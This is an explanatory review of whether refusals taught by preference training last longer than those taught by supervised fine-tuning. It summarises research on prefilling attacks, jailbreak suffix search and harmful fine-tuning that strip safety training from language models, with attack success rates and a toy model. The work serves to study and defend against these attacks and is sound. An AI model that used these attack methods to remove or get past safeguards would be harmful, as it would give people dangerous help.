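# Does Preference Training Make Refusals Harder to Remove than Supervised Fine-Tuning?

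## Two ways of training a model to refuse, and three ways of undoing it

Refusal training, which teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests, takes two broad forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce refusals that someone has written. In preference training, it learns from judgements about which of several answers is better. A short course of further training, a few words placed at the start of the model's answer, or a carefully written prompt can undo either kind of refusal. Some researchers expect refusals from preference training to be more resistant to these attacks, and others expect no difference.

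### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and whatever part of the answer already exists, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it to the answer and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

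The first few tokens of a model's answer strongly affect the rest. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, includes the request "Write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars". An answer that opens with "I cannot" will most likely continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Subject:" will most likely continue as an email.

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, rarely refuses anything. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, found near-zero refusal in base models and reliable refusal in their instruction-tuned versions. Every method below shifts the model's token probabilities so that it refuses the scam request. The methods differ in where the training answers come from and what marks an answer as good or bad.

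### Learning from written refusals

For SFT, a developer pairs the scam request with a complete refusal written by a person or another model. Training raises the probability of each token in that refusal, given the tokens before it. Developers mix such pairs into a much larger set of ordinary questions and answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a share of about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Meta's team collected only a few thousand safety demonstrations for Llama 2 before switching to preference training.

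SFT trains the model only on examples of what to write, so the scam email never appears as something to avoid. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) observed a side effect of this in *ORPO*. When they trained a small model on only the preferred answers from a dataset of human comparisons, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers rose.

### Learning from judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on answers it has written itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model so that its new answers scored higher with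 the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model it started as.

Given the scam request, the SFT model might produce one complete email, one email with a warning attached, and one refusal. Labelers judging safety rank the refusal highest, and the reward model learns to do the same. In the reinforcement-learning phase, the model answers the request repeatedly, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This includes making the harmful email less likely, but only while the model still produces it. In an example from Meta, an early SFT version of Llama 2 wrote the email in full, and a later version, after RLHF, declined and explained why. The two versions were several rounds of development apart, so we can't tell from the example how much RLHF contributed to the change.

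Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't need a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a model can learn directly from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In safety training, the preferred answer can be a refusal and the rejected one harmful text, such as the scam email (*Addition by Subtraction*, 2026). Training then raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful text, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. The pairs stay fixed throughout. The procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline begins by sampling both answers from the starting model, but the pairs can also come from a public dataset of other models' answers, so DPO doesn't always train a model on its own behaviour.

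Hong and colleagues proposed odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. ORPO trains the model to imitate the refusal exactly as SFT does, and adds a mild penalty whenever the scam email is too probable relative to the refusal. It needs neither a frozen copy of the model nor an earlier round of SFT, so it is convenient for experiments that start from a base model.

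RLHF with PPO is a form of online reinforcement learning, which trains a model on answers generated by its current version. GRPO, a newer online algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others. The scores need not come from a model of human preferences. An automatic judge could give the scam email 0 and the refusal 1. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) includes a version of this automatic scoring among its refusal-training methods, with PPO as the algorithm.

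### The usual order of stages

Developers usually combine these methods. The InstructGPT team ran SFT first and reinforcement learning second, and most pipelines since have kept that order. Meta did the same for safety in Llama 2, then added another imitation step, in which the model wrote safer answers under a cautionary instruction and was trained on those answers with the instruction removed. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by a short reinforcement-learning stage, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages, starting with SFT. Sometimes developers repeat the sequence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, reports that the DeepSeek-R1 team ran SFT and then reinforcement learning,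 then did both again.

There are exceptions. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints, or saved versions, that three open projects released after each stage. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and the "RL-Zero" branch of Olmo 3 skipped SFT.

A released "RLHF model" has therefore almost never been trained with RLHF alone, and its refusals may owe more to SFT than the name suggests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers at each stage of training, with no attack involved. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After SFT, the rate for the conversational branch was 3.0%. DPO raised it, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, that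 branch's rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT and ended at 9.8%.

These figures show where most of Olmo 3's safety came from, but they don't measure how well DPO can teach refusal, because the later training stages had many other goals. Similarly, reinforcement learning teaches refusal when something in the reward favours refusing. The RL-Zero models' unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% to 55.7% depending on the training goal, and the highest was well above the base model's rate.

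### What an attacker has to control

Harmful fine-tuning requires control of the model's weights or access to a service that fine-tunes models on customers' data. The attacker trains the model further on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, such as the scam request with a completed email. This is the same method as SFT, but it teaches the model to comply instead of refuse. Researchers also study harmless further training, because refusals can weaken even when the new data contain nothing objectionable. A model's retention is how much of its safety behaviour remains after either kind of training.

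In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first few words of a compliant reply and the model continues from there, as if it had generated them. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can do this. Some commercial interfaces have allowed it too. The first version of *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Anthropic's Claude then let customers steer its answers by prefilling them.

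A jailbreak requires only control of the prompt, which every user has. Meta's annotators tried approaches including role play, false premises, misspellings and languages other than English. Other jailbreaks come from an automated search for text that makes the model comply when added to the request. The search commonly aims to maximize the probability of an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is", so a successful jailbreak may indirectly produce the kind of opening that prefilling inserts directly.

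The attacker's level of access matters when interpreting results, because someone with the model's weights can use all three attacks, while someone with only a chat window can use just the last. A training method may do well against one attack and badly against another, so "harder to remove" means little unless the attack is specified.

### Two measurements

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully under an attack. In the published version of their paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge of each answer. They kept a separate name, harmfulness rate, for the same share when there is no attack. As an invented example:

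- If a model answers 5 of the 330 requests harmfully when nobody interferes, its harmfulness rate is 5/330, or 1.5%.
- If it answers 165 harmfully once an attacker prefills the answers, the ASR is 165/330, or 50%.

An ASR is accurate only if the judge classifies answers correctly. Earlier studies often searched answers for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) objects that such an answer may still contain no harmful help. This matters when comparing training methods, because a method that teaches unusual wording for refusals would look worse than it is.

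KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the next token, it is the sum, over all tokens, of P × ln(P/Q). It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part, and swapping P and Q generally changes the value. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position of the answer to the scam request:

- At the first position, a safety-trained model gives "I" 0.9 and "Subject" 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), about 1.76.
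- At a later position, the models give two tokens 0.6 and 0.4 against 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is about 0.02.

Comparing a safety-trained model with its base model in this way at each position in the answer shows where the training made a difference. RLHF uses the same quantity to penalize the model for drifting from the SFT model.

### Three hypotheses

According to the depth hypothesis, preference training produces more durable refusals than SFT because it uses judgements of the model's own behaviour. SFT trains the model on one good answer, while preference training also lowers the probability of bad answers and, when it is online, of the bad answers this particular model tends to give. Refusals learned this way might involve a broader change in the model than memorising an opening line. Meta's team wrote that RLHF "may make the model more robust to jailbreak attempts", citing earlier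 work at Anthropic.

Research on forgetting supports this indirectly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, and Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, both found that online reinforcement learning on a new task damages a model's existing abilities less than SFT does. But they measured how much old behaviour each method erases, not how long newly taught behaviour survives the next round of training. A method could preserve old behaviour without making new behaviour especially durable.

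According to the shortcut hypothesis, SFT and preference training have much the same effect. Qi and colleagues argue that both mostly change the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment, and they give a reason for each method. In SFT, people who write example refusals do not begin with half a scam email and then decline. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins the email, so the reward model can rarely penalise what would come next. If this is right, training on the model's own answers teaches it little about refusing partway through one.

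The data hypothesis is that how well refusals survive later training depends on their text, not on the method used to teach them. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) take this view in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions and found that half its answers began with "I cannot provide information". They argue that a stock phrase like this is easy to learn and just as easy to overwrite, and that an answer should last longer if it explains what is wrong with the specific request, such as a scam email, in wording the model was already likely to produce. They report better retention of such answers under both SFT and DPO.

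The forgetting research also gives this view some support. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on data generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning, the resulting model learned and forgot as much as one trained with reinforcement learning. By contrast, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) trains the same base models with SFT and with ORPO, and attributes differences in the internal mechanisms of refusal to the training method. But the training data also differed, so some of the difference may come from the data. SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from the safety dataset BeaverTails, while ORPO, which needs pairs of answers, used a separate set of 11,179 prompts built from BeaverTails.

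These hypotheses can all be partly true. Preference training might add some depth while the wording of the refusals adds more, and both effects might be too small to stop a determined attacker. A test can distinguish between the hypotheses only if they predict different results.

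## What the training objectives predict about durability

The three hypotheses differ over what a model has learned to do once an answer has gone wrong. Much of this can be worked out from the training objectives, before any experiment. An objective, or loss, is the quantity that training reduces. It acts directly only on the contexts in the training text, where a context is the prompt plus any part of the answer already written. The methods differ in how often they train the model in the contexts that prefilling creates, and in how strongly they change its behavior there.

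### After a harmful opening

The SFT loss is the sum of −log P(token | request, earlier tokens) over the tokens of a written refusal. For the scam-email request, every context in that sum is the request followed by part of a refusal, so the request followed by "Subject:" never appears. SFT can still change the model's behaviour in that context, because the model uses the same weights in every context, but the loss doesn't measure whether the change is an improvement.

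Online reinforcement learning encounters that context only when the model starts the email by itself. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a paper on how RLHF assigns credit within an answer, explains that the whole answer usually gets one score, with only a rough estimate of which tokens contributed to it, so training pushes most of the tokens in the same direction. A low score therefore makes the email's later lines less likely along with "Subject:".

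Here is a toy case. Before safety training, a model opens with "Subject:" 90% of the time and refuses otherwise. Harmful text follows a "Subject:" opening 95% of the time, and a refusal never turns harmful. Suppose training cuts the harmful opening to 1% and changes nothing after it:

- Overall harm before training is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%.
- Overall harm after training is 0.01 × 0.95, or about 1%.
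- If an attacker prefills "Subject:", harm after training is 95%.

This model would look almost perfectly safe in a test that only sends requests, but online reinforcement learning would struggle to repair it because the model now rarely samples harmful openings. Before training, 900 of every 1,000 sampled answers passed through "Subject:". Now 10 do, so the later positions on the harmful path get about 1% of the on-policy signal (the training signal from answers the model samples itself). Most of those 10 answers go on to be harmful. Only one sample in 2,000 opens harmfully and then recovers, so training rarely has a recovery to reward.

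Young (2026) gives a general version of this argument in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* The paper assumes a fixed harm score for complete answers and proves that the training signal at any position equals a covariance between the model's choice of token there and the harm expected afterwards. If every available token leads to the same expected harm, the signal is zero. This is the case at every position beyond what Young calls the harm horizon, the point after which nothing can change the harm score.

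In the toy case, let p be the probability of the harmful opening and q the probability that harm follows it, so overall harm is p × q. The model computes each probability from a raw score called a logit. The slope of overall harm is p(1 − p)q with respect to the opening's logit and pq(1 − q) with respect to the continuation's. Before training, these slopes are 0.086 and 0.043, so the continuation gets half as strong a push as the opening. Once p has fallen to 1%, they are 0.0094 and 0.0005, so the continuation gets a twentieth as strong a push as the opening.

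A signal of 0.043 is large enough that holding the 95% fixed was too pessimistic. If both logits move freely under plain gradient steps, the probability of harm after the opening falls from 95% to about 82% as the probability of the opening falls from 90% to 1%. Online reinforcement learning therefore teaches some recovery, nearly all of it early on, while the model still misbehaves often. If SFT has brought the opening down to 10% before reinforcement learning begins, harm after the opening only falls to about 94%. Most developers run SFT first, so they lose most of this advantage.

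Young draws a stronger conclusion, that shallow safety training is the best possible solution under standard objectives, so better optimisation wouldn't help. This holds exactly only if the first few tokens fully determine whether an answer is harmful. In the toy case they don't, since the model recovers 5% of the time. Young also points out that real models share weights across positions, so behaviour at late positions can drift during training, but proves that drift beyond the horizon is uncorrelated with harm. Young derives a remedy that adds a penalty whenever the model fails to turn towards refusal after a harmful beginning, with the beginnings drawn from a separate source rather than the model. This changes the training contexts as well as the loss, which gives some support to the data hypothesis.

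### What the rejected answer adds

DPO doesn't have to wait for the model to misbehave, because the harmful answer is already in the dataset. For a request with a refusal as the preferred answer and the scam email as the rejected one, the loss is:

L = −log σ(β × m)

m = log[π(refusal) / π_ref(refusal)] − log[π(email) / π_ref(email)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy of the starting model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the sigmoid function. The margin m measures how much the refusal's probability has grown relative to the email's since training began. The constant β sets how large the margin must be for the loss to be close to zero.

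DPO lowers log π(email), the sum of the log-probabilities of each token in the email given the email so far. This trains the model in the contexts that a prefilling attack creates, and it does so on every pass through the data, even if the model has become unlikely to write the email on its own. SFT on refusals doesn't train the model in these contexts. In theory, this difference is the best reason to expect DPO refusals to hold beyond the first few tokens of a response.

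The difficulty lies in the size of the push. The change that training makes is proportional to:

β × σ(−βm) × [∇log π(refusal) − ∇log π(email)]

where ∇ stands for the direction in weight space that raises a quantity fastest. The weight σ(−βm) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. It applies to the pair as a whole, so a margin won entirely on the first token turns down the signal at every other token too. In the toy case, the refusal's opening rises from 0.1 to 0.99, a factor of 9.9, and the email's opening falls from 0.9 to 0.01, a factor of 90. The margin is then ln(9.9 × 90), or 6.79. With β = 1, the weight is 1/(1 + 891), about 0.001, and training on this pair has practically stopped. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the weight is still 0.34.

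DPO therefore stops as soon as it has fixed the first token when β is large, but not when β is small. A second obstacle to changing later tokens doesn't depend on β. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, so a harmful continuation with 95% probability has a slope of only 0.05. The opening has a combined slope of 1, because any probability the refusal gains there is lost by the email, so it changes 20 times as fast at first. By the time the probability of the harmful opening has fallen to 1%, the probability of harm after that opening has fallen only to about 93%.

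The table gives the toy model's rate of harm when an attacker prefills the opening, once training has brought that opening down to 1%.

| Training method | Opening starts at 90% | SFT has already cut it to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on refusals | 95% | 95% |
| DPO | 93% | 94% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 82% | 94% |

These figures depend on heavy simplifications: the toy case has a single decision after the opening, and its two logits move independently. A real email has hundreds of tokens, and their logits depend on overlapping parameters. DPO with a small β can also continue well past the point shown. If β is 0.1 and training runs until the gradient weight has dropped to 0.1, the probability of harm after the opening falls to about 46%, but by then the opening has a probability of a few in a billion. Preference training can therefore go deeper in the toy case, but the toy case doesn't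 predict that it will under ordinary conditions.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, derive the same fading weight and see it as a reason to distrust DPO for teaching refusal. They object that DPO stops raising the refusal's score once the refusal is far enough ahead of the harmful answer, however probable the refusal actually is, whereas SFT keeps raising it. Their analysis treats a whole answer as a single choice, so it doesn't distinguish early positions from late ones.

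They also worry about answers that appear in neither half of the pair. DPO rewards a gap between two answers, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. Suppose the refusal goes from 10% to 5% and the scam email in the dataset goes from 50% to 0.5%. The refusal has gone from a fifth as likely as the email to ten times as likely, which is a large improvement under DPO's objective. But the combined probability of all other answers has risen from 40% to 94.5%, and some of these could be differently worded scam emails. SFT lowers the probability of every other answer when it raises that of the refusal, because the probabilities must add up to one. In DPO's gradient, the corresponding terms for the two answers cancel out. Zhao and colleagues say unseen answers could become more likely under DPO, depending on how they relate to the ones in the pair. They went on to test DPO against SFT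 under attack, but the algebra alone shows that having a rejected answer isn't purely an advantage.

### Two general accounts of shallowness

Two groups have tried to explain why safety training concentrates on the first tokens regardless of the method. If either explanation is right, the choice between SFT and preference training should make little difference to durability.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from language models' tendency to continue as they have begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. They formally assume that for every pair of a harmful request and an answer in the safety data, and for any small number ε, there is a position after which the base model gives each next token of that answer a probability above 1 − ε. This is a very strong assumption, and it covers harmful answers as well as refusals.

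Proposition 2.1 in Lyu and colleagues' paper concerns the model, regardless of the loss. When a model is almost certain of the next token, small changes to its logits hardly alter the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues show that the gradient of the next-token distribution is then below C√(2ε), where C is a limit on how fast the logits respond to the weights. In Proposition 2.2 they apply this to SFT and DPO, and conclude that late tokens contribute little to either gradient at the start of training, including the late tokens of the rejected answer in DPO. The slope of 0.05 in the toy case is an example of the same effect.

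A further theorem extends the result to many steps of training, but only if the learning rate shrinks as the number of steps grows, so it describes only limited movement. Lyu and colleagues don't analyse online reinforcement learning, but Proposition 2.1 would apply there too, since it doesn't depend on where the training answers come from.

The mechanism is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover the models that Lyu and colleagues measured, because it requires next-token probabilities much closer to 1. They tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions and settled at around 0.5. They argue that this is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, and call it a soft version of their assumption. But the factor √(2ε) is 0.014 at 99.99% certainty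 and rises to 1 at 50%, which is no tighter than a limit that holds for any distribution. An average of 0.5 could also come from a mixture of nearly certain tokens and fairly uncertain ones, and the uncertain ones could then carry a useful signal late in the answer.

They also used SFT to train two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one on ordinary refusals and the other on refusals that came after 50 tokens of harmful text. With 25 harmful tokens prefilled, the attack success rate was 75.3% for the first copy and 3.8% for the second. So SFT can teach a model to recover if the training data include harmful text to recover from. The recovery was fairly specific to harmful text at the start of a response, since the second copy's rate was 18.4% when the harmful text came partway through a refusal. A third copy, trained by SFT on harmful text inserted at its own weakest points, had a rate of 2.7% in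 the same test. The three copies differed only in the contexts they trained on, and the drop from 75.3% to 3.8% is far larger than any difference in the table above.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead propose, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, that the training signal itself weakens over the course of the answer. Later tokens depend on longer chains of earlier ones, which they believe dilutes the signal. They also argue that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive contributions from many terms of the loss. They expect this pattern in SFT, RLHF and DPO because all three train a model that writes one token after another.

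This is less convincing than the argument from consistency. In a transformer, the error at any position passes back through the same number of layers, so it isn't clear why a later token should have a weaker direct signal. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their evidence is mostly about finished models. They count tokens that the base model rates as more probable than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 of these at the first few positions and 35 from the fifteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which come from different releases, so some of the difference may not be due to safety training.

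A more direct test penalised base-favoured tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating, which cut the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack from 47.5% to 0.2%. This is good evidence that the base model's preferences survive at later positions and that attackers benefit from them. It doesn't show that a decaying gradient is why they survive, since other explanations, including Young's, would predict the same result.

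### How far training moves the model

Research on forgetting also bears on durability. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they ran dozens of versions with SFT and with GRPO, then compared the runs with the best trade-off between the new task and older abilities. The models trained with GRPO forgot less, even though the training used only a right-or-wrong reward and no explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model.

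Of the quantities tested, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods, and in the language models it accounted for 71%. Changes in the weights and in internal activations were much worse predictors. In the small experiment it was also possible to calculate which correct labels were closest to the model's existing behaviour, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

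On the science task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared forgetting under GRPO, SFT, and two other methods. One learned only from the model's own correct answers, and it behaved like GRPO. The other was SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO, which they trained on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers. It behaved like SFT. Training on the model's own output reduced forgetting, while including rejected answers didn't help. The term "preference training" therefore covers methods that differ in how much forgetting they cause.

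Shenfeld and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that online learning converges to the solution nearest the original model. If we sample answers from a model and keep only the correct ones, we get the distribution closest to the original, in KL divergence, among those that are always correct. They prove that repeating such updates leads to the nearest correct model if the family of models is suitably well behaved and the reward is 0 or 1.

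In the toy case, 1,000 answers from the untrained model include 855 harmful answers, 100 refusals and 45 recoveries from a harmful opening. If we train a model to reproduce only the 145 harmless answers, it will begin with the harmful opening "Subject:" 31% of the time and then always recover. Its KL divergence from the original model is ln(1000/145), or 1.93. A model that always refuses from the first word is further away, at ln 10, or 2.30. The harmless model closest to the original is therefore the one that withstands prefilling, which is the clearest theoretical support for the depth hypothesis.

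This support is fragile. The plain gradient steps behind the table left the rate of harm after a harmful opening at 82%, far from the nearest solution. If SFT has already cut the rate of harmful openings to 1%, filtering 10,000 answers yields only five recoveries to learn from. The argument also applies equally to SFT on filtered answers and to reinforcement learning, so the benefit it predicts comes from the source of the data.

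These results concern what reinforcement learning erases, not how long the behaviour it teaches will last, and none of the benchmarks measured refusal. A small shift from the starting model could make the new behaviour easier to remove, because an attacker would have less to undo. It could also make the behaviour harder to remove, because it might build on the model's existing tendencies and so be disturbed less by later training. The theory of forgetting doesn't predict which will happen.

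### Do the general limits on alignment separate the methods?

Two well-known theoretical papers argue that safety training is inherently fragile. Neither proves anything about how SFT compares with preference training, though each suggests something about the comparison.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. They assume that the two parts remain distinguishable, in that each new sentence written by the bad part provides at least a certain amount of evidence, d, about which part wrote it. (They call this quantity β, but it has nothing to do with the β in DPO.) A prompt made of such sentences gradually convinces the model that it is in bad company. Their main theorem states that a prompt of this many sentences is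 enough to bring the model within ε of the bad part's behaviour:

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d

Safety training that makes α smaller lengthens the required prompt, but only logarithmically, and the model remains unsafe for any positive α. The theorem covers jailbreak prompts with the weights fixed, not harmful fine-tuning.

The formula has no term for the training method, so SFT and RLHF could only affect its result through the values of α and d they produce. Wolf and colleagues suspect that RLHF improves α but worsens d. They estimated d for two traits, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and found it about five times smaller in a pretrained model without safety training than in Llama 2 13B Chat. By making bad behaviour rarer, RLHF may also have made it stand out more, which would help an attacker.

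Some invented values show how this could matter. With ε = 0.1, a model with α = 0.01 and d = 4 needs a prompt of about 2.1 sentences. A model with α = e^−20 and d = 20 needs only 1.2, even though its bad part is five million times rarer. The second model would look much safer in ordinary use but be easier to jailbreak. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. They had no model trained with SFT alone, and Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and preference training, so SFT could equally be responsible for the higher d. They also had to use a separately fine-tuned model in place of the "bad part", which can't be extracted from the original.

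Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, do address further fine-tuning. They treat a language model as a program for compressing its training data, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. In their analysis, the model compresses three datasets together: a huge one for pretraining, a small one for alignment and a very small one for later fine-tuning. As the fine-tuning dataset grows, compression of the other two worsens. It worsens faster for the alignment data, by a factor roughly equal to the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data, so with 1,000 times as much pretraining data, alignment deteriorates about 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues call this tendency to return to pretraining elasticity, and compare the datasets to springs in series, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring.

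The theorem uses only the sizes of the datasets and an assumption about how their data is distributed. Its only assumption about the training objective is that the model learns to predict all the data as well as it can. This fits SFT quite well. It is hard to see how it fits preference pairs, where training aims to make one of the two texts less likely, or online reinforcement learning, which has no fixed dataset to compress. Strictly, the theorem covers only SFT, but if it is extended to the other methods, it predicts that durability depends on the amount of alignment data and not on the method.

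Their experiments have a similar gap. In one set, they ran SFT on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, saved three successive versions and compared how hard it was to move forwards and backwards between them. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in the closest case).

In another set of experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour (either safe answers to harmful questions or positive film reviews), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models with more good training scored higher at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended up lower. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This seems to conflict with the spring analogy, in which a larger alignment dataset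 should be stiffer. Ji and colleagues explain it by distance: the models with more good training had moved further from pretraining, and so had further to spring back. If that is correct, a method that reaches the same level of safety with a smaller shift should be more durable, and online reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate.

Ji and colleagues tested DPO in an appendix and concluded that the choice of algorithm doesn't affect elasticity. But they taught the good behaviour with SFT and used DPO only to reverse it, and only on film reviews. The experiment shows that DPO can undo what SFT has taught. Testing whether refusals taught with DPO last longer would require using DPO in the first step.

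## Evidence that safety training is only a few tokens deep

In theory, safety training changes the start of an answer more than the rest. The best-known evidence that this happens in practice comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared the chat models Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT with their base models.

### Refusals that open with a stock phrase

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the HEx-PHI instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test how much safety such phrases provide by themselves, Qi and colleagues prefilled the base models' answers with them. Without a prefilled phrase, the Llama-2 base model answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. Prefilling "I cannot" lowered the rate to 16.4%, and prefilling "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered it to 2.1%. The longer phrase lowered the Gemma base model's rate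 from 85.4% to 1.0%.

Base models learn from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help. A developer could therefore make a base model look safe just by making it likely to open with one of these refusal phrases. The toy case assumed that a refusal never turns harmful, and for the longer phrases this is nearly true even without safety training.

Qi and colleagues then checked whether real safety training works this way. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each instruction, and measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at every position in those answers. In both model families the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next token much as its base model does.

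Prefilling tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat support this. The model gave harmful answers 0% of the time with no prefilled text and 42.1% of the time when the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled. The rate peaked at 57.0% with 40 tokens. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, which keeps these rates low. Even the base model reached only 68.6% without prefilling, so 57.0% is a large loss of safety.

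Qi and colleagues argue that shallowness also explains some attacks that don't directly alter the answer. One, GCG, searches automatically for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening more likely. They ran ten 500-step searches on 50 harmful requests, and the three most successful averaged an ASR of 36.5% on HEx-PHI. Another attack samples answers under many randomness settings and keeps the most harmful one, which gives the model many chances to start with something other than its usual opening. This attack had an ASR of 54.9%.

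### Six steps of harmful fine-tuning

The same researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of 64. Before this fine-tuning, the model answered 1.5% of the test requests harmfully. That share rose to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six updates cover the 100 examples fewer than four times.

The loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens of the harmful answers, and the attacked model also diverged most from the original there. This fits the idea that the attack mainly has to change how answers begin. The evidence for shallowness is that the loss was much lower on later tokens, which means they were already fairly likely under the model given the opening. A high loss on the opening alone wouldn't show shallowness, because any model that reliably refuses gives a compliant opening a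 low probability.

Harmless fine-tuning data had a similar effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", so training it on responses that start directly with the answer also produced large gradients on the first tokens. Ten updates on a dialogue-summarisation dataset raised the harmfulness rate to 22.1%, and a full run of more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the large gradients on the first tokens accidentally disrupt refusal openings. Gemma lost almost no safety on the same data, but Qi and colleagues trained it at a quarter of the learning rate.

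### Teaching a model to recover

If shallowness causes these failures, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests to write safety recovery examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. The refusal came at the start half of the time and otherwise after a random number of harmful tokens, up to 100. They used SFT to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, mixed with ordinary requests and the model's own answers to them. The model remained about as useful as before, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, going from 51.8% to 49.5%.

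The ASR with five prefilled tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The team also trained versions with shorter harmful beginnings. The table gives each version's ASR (%) by the number of tokens the attacker prefills.

| Longest harmful beginning in training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 8.8 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 40.0 |
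| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

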